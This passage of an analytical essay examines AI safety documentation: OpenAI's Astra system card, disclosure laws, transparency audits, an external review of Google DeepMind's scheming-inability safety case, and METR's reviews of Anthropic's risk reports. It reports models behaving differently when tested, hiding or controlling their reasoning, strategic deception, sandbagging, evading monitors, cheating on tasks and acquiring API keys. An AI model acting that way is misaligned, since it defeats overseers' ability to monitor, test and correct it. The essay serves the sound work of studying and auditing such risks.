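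Another outside tester, Apollo Research, had three days to test Astra. It saw few cases of deception but did not consider this substantial evidence either way, because Astra's reasoning so often referred to being tested. OpenAI published that opinion, which a company that wanted only to reassure readers could have left out.

One of the card's biology tests is supposed to measure tacit knowledge. It has 60 multiple-choice questions, including some that a person could normally answer only by knowing people in the field or by having tried the procedure. Astra scored 63 percent, or 38 questions. OpenAI also reports a score of 90 percent, or 54 questions, which counts every refusal and evasive answer as correct to avoid underestimating the model. The experts' mark was 80 percent. Whether Astra passes therefore depends on how the 16 questions it refused or evaded are scored, which readers can work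 out from the card. In Collins's terms, the test covers relational tacit knowledge, because somebody had to put each answer into words to write the question.

### Doubts, reasons and thresholds

The Astra card includes many of the builders' doubts, while safety analysis reports for reactors had little room for them. OpenAI warns that the absence of attacks on the decoy does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. It also expects that it will soon have much less confidence in detecting many forms of misbehaviour if later models become harder to monitor at the same pace. The card opens with a dated log of changes, which Parnas and Clements would have left out. The log records that, six days after publication, OpenAI expanded its discussion of what the alignment tests could not establish. It also notes that a wrongly configured health test had given incorrect scores.

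OpenAI gives much less detail about its reasons. It justifies releasing Astra, despite the drop in how well people can monitor it, only by comparing the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, and doesn't say how much misbehaviour would have been too much. It also promises not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit", but doesn't give the limit in that passage. Where the company does use thresholds, the link between evidence and action is easier to follow. It judged that Astra had reached "Critical", the level of hacking ability for which its policy requires safeguards even when only employees use the model, and it described the safeguards it added.

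Readers of Anthropic's recent cards have made similar complaints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the card for two versions of one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains why there are two. Fable's extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity allow the company to offer it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. But Mowshowitz wanted to know what result would have crossed Anthropic's next threshold for biological weapons, which the company decided the model had not crossed. He agreed with that decision but disagreed with another, on AI systems that speed up AI research, and described the whole process as gathering data and then going by "vibes".

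The other complaint is about test awareness. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internals during its behavioural audit and found signs, in 43 percent of the transcripts, that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or even in which direction. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. Both critics worked from the published card, so they could see that a step in the argument was missing but could not supply it.

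### Training data and the European form

OpenAI describes the training data in a single sentence in the main section of the Astra card, calling the datasets "diverse" and saying that it filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It had given slightly more detail in the card for GPT-5.6, where it named three sources: the public internet, partner companies, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Anthropic is no more forthcoming. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training section from earlier cards, and *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the earlier Fable 5, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

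By the day before the card came out, OpenAI had written down much more about Astra's data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and conversations from ChatGPT and Codex where users' settings allow it. Earlier OpenAI models generated some of the data, and professionals wrote examples of office work.

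The same company described the same model in both documents in the same week, and it told readers more where an official form had a field for the information. Tacit knowledge therefore does not explain the difference between the documents.

The form has its own limits. Its top box is "more than 10 trillion tokens," so a reader can't tell 11 trillion from 100 trillion. OpenAI described the websites it crawled most by category, such as patent archives and government sites, without naming any. It names only its own crawler, GPTBot, and gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although OpenAI was founded in late 2015. There is probably an ordinary explanation, such as older pages from someone else's archive, but a reader has to guess it, while an official could ask OpenAI.

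The template also collects hardly any reasons for design choices. A reader learns that OpenAI used synthetic data where specialised material was scarce, but not how much of it there was or what the company tried first.

### What the laws require

By December 2026, four sets of rules covered documents of this kind, though two did not yet apply. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models.

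| Rule | What developers must write | What goes only to officials | What developers may withhold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | A model report on the model, its serious risks, the tests and the reasons for going ahead | The full report, which goes to the EU's AI Office | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires; from the public summary, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Applies to signatories; the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 |
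| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises the assessment of catastrophic risks | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company, and reports of serious incidents | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California, after amendments in 2026 | Incident reports, normally due within 72 hours | Similar material to California | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 |
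| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation of the system's design, data, tests and oversight | Nearly all of it, when an authority asks | Nothing relevant from the authorities, who must keep it confidential | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

The European model report comes closest to requiring all four kinds of content. The developer must describe how it trained the model and how that differed from the training of its earlier models. It must justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margin, and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it reached the decision. Officials are entitled to something close to an answer to Mowshowitz's question about what result would have crossed the threshold. For the main tests, the developer includes random samples of the model's inputs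 and outputs, so officials can see some raw material as well as percentages.

The public may see none of this, because signatories publish a summary only as far as people need it to assess or reduce the risks. Nobody outside OpenAI and the AI Office can tell whether the Astra file contains fuller reasons than the card.

SB 53 requires less explanation. The biggest developers must summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part, and they may do so within a system card. They don't have to record rejected designs. If a developer removes material, it must describe the kind of material and the reason for removing it, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for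 a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the stricter duties.

California's emergency services office also receives regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses only internally. Companies do not have to produce a system card for such a model, so officials may be the only outsiders who read anything about it.

Technical documentation for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices, must include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The AI Act requires the same in the files that developers of general-purpose models must produce for the AI Office on request. These provisions require design rationale more explicitly than the American reactor rules do, but those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters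 Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Engineers building those systems now may no longer be working on them by then, and the nuclear industry's experience suggests that reconstructing their reasons will cost more than recording them now.

### Audits of the documents

Researchers have started to measure how much these documents leave out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each thing a company disclosed. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, but many of the indicators had changed, so the drop doesn't reliably show that companies became more secretive. Companies disclosed especially little about training data and computing power. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.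 If one company can score 95, the others are mostly choosing not to disclose, though IBM may have less to lose from telling competitors how it works.

Test results have gaps as well. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt, the maximum length of the answer and the amount of randomness allowed. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and measure. Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same thing, the outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of the settings and the developers supplied none.

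Such details can change a score. When more than one organisation had published the same measurement, the results differed by more than the audit's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. For 98.2 percent of model-test pairs, only one party had published a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. The audit covers AI testing in general, most of which has little to do with safety, and its software may have missed settings that developers described in ordinary prose. Still, any tester has these settings in a configuration file and needs no insight to copy them out.

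McCaslin and colleagues (2025) wrote STREAM, a standard for reporting tests on chemical and biological weapons, where errors could matter most. It covers how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and graded it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, how people score on it, and how the results affected the company's decision. STREAM is a checklist for developers and their readers, so it does not show how well the industry complies.

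The Astra card does well on several of these points. For a set of 322 virology questions, OpenAI reports who wrote them, how it scored answers, and that 36 experts averaged 22.1 percent. It set its warning mark at 31 percent, about what the top fifth of experts achieved, and Astra scored 55.8 percent. How OpenAI got from scores to a decision is harder to follow. Astra passed the mark on three of four tests, and OpenAI treated it as "High" risk as a precaution, but noted that two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative.

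In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues (2025) proposed that every evaluation should come with an account of who the testers were, what access they had, and who could change the findings. Most of the existing reports they examined left out important parts of this, such as conflicts of interest. They want these accounts to include details like Apollo's three days and AISI's complaint of limited time.

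Better forms may not be enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone cannot justify trust, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and the rest takes expertise to interpret. Readers also can't tell whether a company has softened or held back a bad result. The paper calls for independent auditors with access to training records and staff. Several of these researchers work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the reanalysis of Study 329, which depended on access to the original forms, supports it.

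### Reasons that nobody has

A relief valve opens at 16 bar because somebody chose 16, but a training program sets the numbers inside an AI model, as it does in a network that finds runways. For each number *w*, the program works out how much the model's error would grow if *w* rose slightly. It then moves *w* a small step in the other direction:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × *s*

Here *s* is how much the error grows per unit increase in *w*, and *η* is a step size chosen by the developers. If *w* is 0.50, *s* is 2 and *η* is 0.01, the new value is 0.48. The program repeats this many times for each of billions of numbers. Developers could log every step, but the only reason they could record for each change is that it reduced the error. Reading the log would not show why the finished model sometimes ignores a warning.

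For example, the Astra card reports that OpenAI tested whether models could obey odd instructions about their own chain of thought, such as alternating capital and small letters throughout. This matters because a model that can control its reasoning might also be able to hide things in it. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent. OpenAI doesn't know why Astra does so much better and is still investigating. It has found that the ability grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, and that it rose along with Astra's ability to solve problems without writing anything down. The company is fairly sure that it did not cause the change by grading the reasoning directly, and quite sure that a change of architecture was not responsible.

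Interviewing OpenAI's staff would not have produced the missing explanation, just as no interview could have explained the short lead in Collins's lasers. This weakens the case for leaving safety to the builders, because they have no private answer to such questions to protect or pass on. They do have the model, its training records and the computers to run experiments.

The people who chose the data, the tasks and the scoring rules usually had reasons that they could write down. OpenAI says it improved Astra's behaviour through changes that ranged from the mix of training data to the way it graded the model's work. Its staff must know what they changed, and a reviewer would like to know too. The card does sometimes include this kind of detail. For example, OpenAI says it built no training exercises to match the decoy server test, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. Without that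 information, a reader could not tell whether Astra had learned to leave other people's servers alone or had only learned to pass this test.

Suppose a team starts rewarding short reasoning to save money, and the model later leaves important steps out of its reasoning. A dated note about the reward would give an investigator a possible cause to test, though it would not prove that the reward caused the omission. Anyone with the note and enough computing power, even someone outside the team, could train two small models, one with the reward and one without, and compare them. The experiment would cost money, and small models don't always behave like large ones.

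### The departure of David Robinson

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October 2026. He called its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

A charge about culture is hard for outsiders to check, and this one doesn't identify a false statement in any system card. But few people can have known better than the person who made it how OpenAI's test results and internal arguments became published text. The Astra card is frank about the model, but it presents the company's view throughout, and a company is unlikely to publish an employee's opinion that its culture is broken. SB 53 provides another route by forbidding developers to punish staff who work on serious risks for telling the authorities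 about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. An employee with a more general concern may still have to resign to be heard.

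## Google DeepMind's safety case, reviewed mainly from the published paper

In spring 2025 Google DeepMind published two documents about the safety of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. One was a six-page model card, released three weeks after the public first got access to the model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that a governance expert called the card "meager" and that lawmakers complained that it lacked detail on outside testing. The other was a research paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which contained a safety case for the model.

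A group of outsiders later spent three months examining that case with very little help from the company. Their review, dated April 2026, is good evidence of what skilled readers can and cannot judge from a published safety document.

### The argument that Gemini could not scheme

A model schemes if it covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It is hard to show that a model has no such aims, so Phuong and colleagues argued instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of doing severe harm by scheming. Their argument depends on two abilities, stealth (getting around oversight) and situational awareness (discovering and using relevant facts about the setting in which the model is running).

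| Part of the case | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model could not cause severe harm in a given deployment, even if it was misaligned | The next two claims |
| First premise | To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the best humans and basic situational awareness | Earlier papers, and a comparison with how companies oversee employees |
| Second premise | The model lacks at least one of these abilities | Tests |

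The logic is sound. If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. But the conclusion depends heavily on the first premise. Suppose a reader is 95 percent sure that the model lacks stealth, but only 70 percent sure that severe harm requires stealth. The chance that both are true could be as low as

0.95 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.65.

Even perfect tests of stealth would raise this figure only to 0.70, because a model without stealth might still be able to do the same harm openly.

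Phuong and colleagues considered three kinds of harm inside the company: sabotage of code, research and people's decisions. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those employees to succeed.

For the second premise, Google DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes some of them. In one stealth test, the model handles customer support tickets and can work faster by breaking the rules, but loses points if an occasional check catches it. In one awareness test, the task requires more text than the model's settings let it produce at a time, so the model can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its own settings.

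Phuong and colleagues concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's results that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. They expected the safety case to hold for its immediate successors over about four months.

### How the review worked

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Phuong clarified the intended top-level claim before they started, and Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

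They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which aims for a case so thorough that no credible doubt could change its conclusion. Safety engineers call such a doubt a "defeater". *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unexpected turbulence higher up, which would defeat the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind.

The six reviewers first read about safety cases, then read the Gemini paper separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not just adopt each other's views. Next they examined the case's purpose and scope and checked each step of its logic. They modelled the system themselves and identified four ways it might cause severe harm. Finally, they weighed the evidence, looked for counter-examples and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case did not justify its conclusion. Throughout, they tried to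 show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends.

The reviewers' pooled notes from the first reading already contained many of the doubts they later developed in detail. The reviewers who spotted the most had more experience with AI, AI evaluation and safety assurance. That experience mattered even though none of it came from building Gemini.

The builders' own doubts also helped. Barrett and colleagues credit Google DeepMind with having already noted 10 of the 20 defeaters on the final list. Phuong and colleagues warned, for example, that a model might act too fast for human overseers, and that commercial pressure might weaken the oversight. They also called some of their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advised readers to take the human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt". The builders shared much of their judgement this way, but they did not explain why the remaining risks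 were acceptable.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the case had important gaps for a decision with such high stakes. They also called it an excellent example to work on and unusually explicit for a public justification for releasing an AI model. Their view that the review was valuable is less independent, because one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method they used. Nobody compared their findings with those of an internal team or of outsiders using another method.

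### What the reviewers could not find

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether missing material existed inside Google DeepMind. The last column of this table gives the most likely explanation for each gap, but only the company could confirm these explanations.

| Missing item | What the reviewers had instead | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The decision that the case supported | A model card that cited the case without making its role clear | Unwritten but writable, probably in one sentence |
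| A definition of severe harm | Examples such as cyberattacks, with no threshold | Possibly nonexistent, since another company paper deliberately left the threshold open |
| A model of the system | No clear statement of whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards | Unwritten but writable, since the engineers must know what they connected |
| A model of its surroundings | The phrase "internal deployment", without the teams, permissions or forms of oversight | Probably unpublished, at least in part, since a company needs records of access to run such a system |
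| A hazard analysis with causes, severity and likelihood | Three informal descriptions of possible sabotage | Possibly nonexistent |
| The threat modelling behind the claim about human oversight | A short paragraph comparing models with employees | Unpublished or nonexistent |

All of these gaps seem to involve knowledge that people could have put into words. For example, Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for assessing its models, later defined the term in a single sentence, as release to Google employees for internal use.

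In the other paper, Google DeepMind said that society should decide which harms count as severe. That is reasonable, but a safety case still needs a limit that readers can check its claim against. Barrett and colleagues adopted their own, based on a state law and British government guidance: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

The reviewers also built a model of the system with eleven components, including the people who assign tasks, the software that gives the model access to tools, and the monitors. This took time that they could have spent examining the company's actual arrangements. They write that they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents if they had been working closely with Google DeepMind. The NRC did much the same with Oklo, but it had the power to refuse a licence.

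### What they could check without inside knowledge

The reviewers could test the safety case's premise about oversight against public history. Its diagram includes the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate, cost Britain alone up to £2.3 billion. This happened without any stealth, because the update went through a trusted channel and the normal controls failed to stop it.

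This disproves the claim as worded. It is weaker evidence against the narrower argument about scheming, because CrowdStrike's staff were not trying to cause harm. But a scheming model might be able to pass off a similar change as an honest mistake.

The review's second main example is weaker. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. That loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Barrett and colleagues mention Société Générale only briefly, but that case fits the argument better, because a trader there deliberately hid unauthorised bets that cost the bank billions of euros.

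Checking the cited papers also required no access to the company. Phuong and colleagues cited work by Richard Ngo and others to support the view that severe harm requires situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues found that the same work also describes failures that do not require it, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in its reward.

The reviewers found a further weakness by reading the test descriptions. They counted about three distinct tests among the eleven awareness tests, because nine require the model to realise that it must change a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

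An invented calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model without situational awareness is 1.5 times as likely to fail each test as a model that has it. If a model fails eleven independent tests, the odds that it lacks awareness rise by a factor of

1.5¹¹ ≈ 86.

With only three independent tests, they rise by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. Barrett and colleagues gave no such figures because they thought any numbers would be too subjective. They judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do these tasks, and weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

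Barrett and colleagues thought two of the five stealth tests were informative. One asked the model to cover its tracks, and the other asked it to evade a monitor. In a third test, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without being detected, which is not very reassuring about human oversight.

The paper did not show the reviewers how well Google's monitors worked in practice, and they could not inspect the records of the company's own systems. They also could not find out whether a model had deliberately underperformed on the tests (sandbagging), though they could point out the possibility.

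### Which objections hold

The clearest objection is that the conclusion is too broad. Phuong and colleagues' argument is about scheming, but the conclusion in their diagram covers any severe harm by a misaligned model. Barrett and colleagues understood that the developers chose the broad wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would stop severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But the CrowdStrike outage shows that ordinary oversight doesn't always stop severe harm. The developers could fix part of the problem by adding "through scheming" to the conclusion.

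The premise about stealth would still be weak after that change. A model might not need exceptional stealth if people approve its code without reading it closely. It might also learn about its surroundings from documents a user gives it, without working them out itself. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged several differences between models and employees, but did not show that the comparison still holds despite them.

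Barrett and colleagues also objected to the case's either-or form and recommended that the developers show that the model lacks both abilities. Doing so would add a sensible safety margin, but the either-or form is not a logical error. Their examples of models doing harm with only one ability challenge the first premise rather than the argument's logic.

The review partly overstates another criticism. In places it describes the tests as covering only the language model at the core of the system, but it also describes an agent that worked on a Linux computer and could change files and sometimes its own code. A weaker form of the criticism holds, because most of the tests took place in one session and did not reproduce the permissions, memory and monitors of a real deployment.

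They also argued that tests of a system's outward behaviour cannot establish the failure rates that safety-critical industries often require, on the order of one in a billion. This is a strong objection to "could not" in the diagram, but a weaker one to "almost certainly incapable" in the paper's summary. Downer makes a similar point about aircraft tests, but airliners have long service records, which a new AI model lacks.

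### Decisions made during development

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers in general use safety cases. Their 13 examples do not include the Gemini paper, but the criticism applies to it. They argue that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model because tests found nothing dangerous. In older industries, engineers develop the safety case alongside the system and keep it up to date until the system is retired. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and a successful test is only part of the argument.

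For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, Feakins and colleagues would want the developers to record their decisions at each stage. The developers might explain that they could not remove all the dangerous material from the training data, describe how they later trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and state who accepted the remaining risk.

The Gemini tests used artificial tasks as stand-ins for sabotage, so a reviewer would want to know whether training had included similar tasks or had taught the model to hide suspicious reasoning. Someone defending the Gemini case could argue that an argument about inability doesn't need this history, just as drug reviewers can usually do without the history of a molecule, but drug trials use real patients rather than stand-ins.

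Google DeepMind has shown that it can document such decisions. It discloses that it trained Gemini 3 Pro with penalties for long reasoning, to make the model more efficient. With minor exceptions, the other rewards did not depend on the written reasoning, and the company believes this avoided putting much pressure on the model to produce reasoning that looked safe but was misleading. The disclosure is only a few sentences long, and it gives outside researchers something to test.

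Barrett and colleagues similarly argue in one of their counter-cases that good test results are not enough unless the company also shows how it controls later changes to the model and protects the testing software from interference. A model that helps write that software could weaken the tests used on its successor.

### A research paper or a basis for release

Google DeepMind may have meant the safety case as research. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* called the levels for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The lack of a full hazard analysis is much easier to excuse if the Gemini paper was a proposal for how to build such a case. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, and attribute its shortcomings to the state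 of the field, not to Google DeepMind in particular.

But the company did use the argument in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Outside testers had found that the model showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. The model had solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. The report gives the number of stealth challenges as five in one section and four in another, without explaining the difference.

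Google DeepMind also looked for signs of sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro, using automated checks and reading some of the transcripts. It found none, but it found cases where the model indicated that it knew its surroundings were artificial. The search partly addresses a doubt about the earlier case, although outsiders would need the transcripts to check the conclusion.

The reviewers had also noted that the case covered what a model could do but not how often it would try to misbehave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, reports misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated scenarios, and up to 8 percent in a more adversarial version of the test. A claim that a model is incapable of severe harm needs stronger support if the model sometimes tries to misbehave.

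Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a detailed reply to the review. It released a new version of its framework on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, so it cannot be a response to the published text. The new version treats stealth and situational awareness as a formal threshold. When a model reaches that threshold, the company must periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive uses inside Google. The framework requires a full safety case only at higher thresholds and cites the 2025 paper in its definition of "safety case". Its glossary distinguishes "severe" harm from "significant" harm but defines neither.

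The new rules do not guarantee that outsiders will see the assessments. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on its tests for AI research and misalignment but was too inconsistent to reach the thresholds. The commentary criticizes the company for publishing only a brief summary. Barrett and colleagues could not have discovered from a summary like that that nine of the eleven awareness tests were nearly the same.

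## Anthropic's risk reports, reviewed with access to staff and unpublished material

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments about risk, in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worked almost entirely from a published paper, but METR also read unpublished material and questioned Anthropic's staff before publishing its opinion. It recorded much of what it had to ask for, so its reviews show fairly directly what Anthropic's documents left out.

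### What Anthropic writes and how METR rates it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers all of the company's activities, including models that only its own staff use, whereas a system card describes a single release. The report describes Anthropic's safeguards and rates the risk from each of four threats. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research, for example, as "very low". Two earlier documents dealt only with sabotage, meaning actions that a model takes on its own, such as poisoning its successor's training data, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

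METR rates each main claim on whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether the reasoning holds up, and whether METR agrees. The separate ratings help distinguish missing facts from weak arguments. An objection is "significant" if it raises real doubt about a claim, and "critical" if it would probably change the conclusion. METR had no critical objections in any of the three reviews, and each time it agreed that the risk was low or very low.

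### A checklist for what nobody thought to mention

Anthropic (2025) called the first exchange a pilot of "a potential future accountability process". No decision depended on it, because Anthropic had already concluded that its model, Claude Opus 4, was not capable enough to require such a report under company policy. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) after about ten weeks of work.

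Reviewers cannot ask about facts they have no reason to suspect, so METR wrote an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests. Another was that the company knew of no reason why the model's visible reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. The broadest was that Anthropic had withheld no other information that researchers would consider essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities.

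Anthropic completed the checklist, but its answers remain unpublished. The checklist is a sensible way to reach what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, because an engineer who has never thought to mention something has to mention it or confirm that there is nothing to add.

Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus 4 being unable to hide its reasoning during complex tasks. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may keep the intention and stop writing it down, so METR asked how much pressure of this kind Opus 4 had experienced. Anthropic first answered that the amount was negligible, which was probably wrong. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Whoever filled in the checklist evidently did not know this, and asking them more questions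 would not have helped until someone investigated.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact other employees too. METR managed only one interview before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on ten answers. In a separate post, METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many claims, and that its methods "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

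An earlier version of the review contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections, while the published version has 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so the exchange settled more than 11 of the original 23. Anthropic resolved many of these by revising its report, so its first draft had left out a good deal that the company was able to write down.

METR wanted readers to know how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. Anthropic added a sentence saying that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic kept the estimate private, and METR could not verify it.

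METR had other doubts that no document could resolve. It suspected that Opus 4 might have learned to act on simple bad aims as if by instinct, without putting them into words. METR recommended new experiments, such as testing whether the model could tell an evaluation from real use.

### Private answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) took about three weeks, during which METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. The answers changed its opinion in both directions:

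| Subject | What Anthropic told METR privately | Effect on METR's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's reasoning mentions cheating when it cheats on impossible tasks | It generally does | METR dropped a minor objection |
| The model's score in a test of very rare misbehaviour, which Anthropic had called unreliable without giving the score | The score was low | METR dropped a minor objection |
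| Why the model refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research | A cause that METR does not disclose | METR dropped a minor objection |
| A scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power | Further results, and the fact that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, which people then checked briefly | METR reduced a significant objection to a minor one |
| A test of completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed | The experiments had flaws, and the true score was probably lower than the published one | METR worried slightly less about this ability and slightly more about errors in Anthropic's other experiments |
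| How training had changed since Claude Opus 4.5 | Details that METR does not disclose | METR became less willing to infer the new model's behaviour from the old one's |

Anthropic could have included the answers in the first two rows in its report in one sentence each. In the last two rows, however, the private information weakened Anthropic's case. A reader with only the published report would have worried too much about one test score and trusted the other experiments too much.

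Anthropic also gave METR more details about the model's tendency to acquire API keys, the codes that give software access to online services. The company said this behaviour had no clear source, so its staff had no explanation to pass on.

Commercial secrecy explains little of what the public report lacked. Anthropic had removed five passages from it, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and found that they did not greatly influence its conclusions. It thought that, apart from some information in one passage, publishing them would have hurt Anthropic somewhat without helping the public much. Most of the answers in the table came from correspondence and were not in even the unredacted report.

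METR rated 15 claims in the report. It had significant objections to the reasoning behind eight of them, but none to the adequacy of the information behind any of the 15. That suggests the reasoning was weaker than the disclosure. However, METR gave these ratings after receiving answers to its questions, and a member of the public would have had more reason to object to missing information.

The two main objections were that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's own tests of how long a task each model could complete added to its doubts. It caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although it had not tested the two models in quite the same way. METR was more confident in its final conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major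 incident.

Anthropic revised its report in response to the draft review, and METR then reviewed the new version. METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two significant and six minor objections that METR could now withdraw. In its announcement, METR (2026) still recommends the first review to readers because it describes the report as METR originally received it. Parnas and Clements would have left the earlier mistakes out of the record. By publishing both reviews, METR lets readers see which weaknesses Anthropic's own checks had missed.

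### A survey of sixteen employees

The third review concerns the threat from automated research. If AI systems could do the work of whole research teams, technology might advance fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries or to give AI systems with dangerous goals an opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields and argued that Opus 4.6 was far from automating it.

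Anthropic had few useful tests left because its models had already reached top scores on most of them. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for this ability required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

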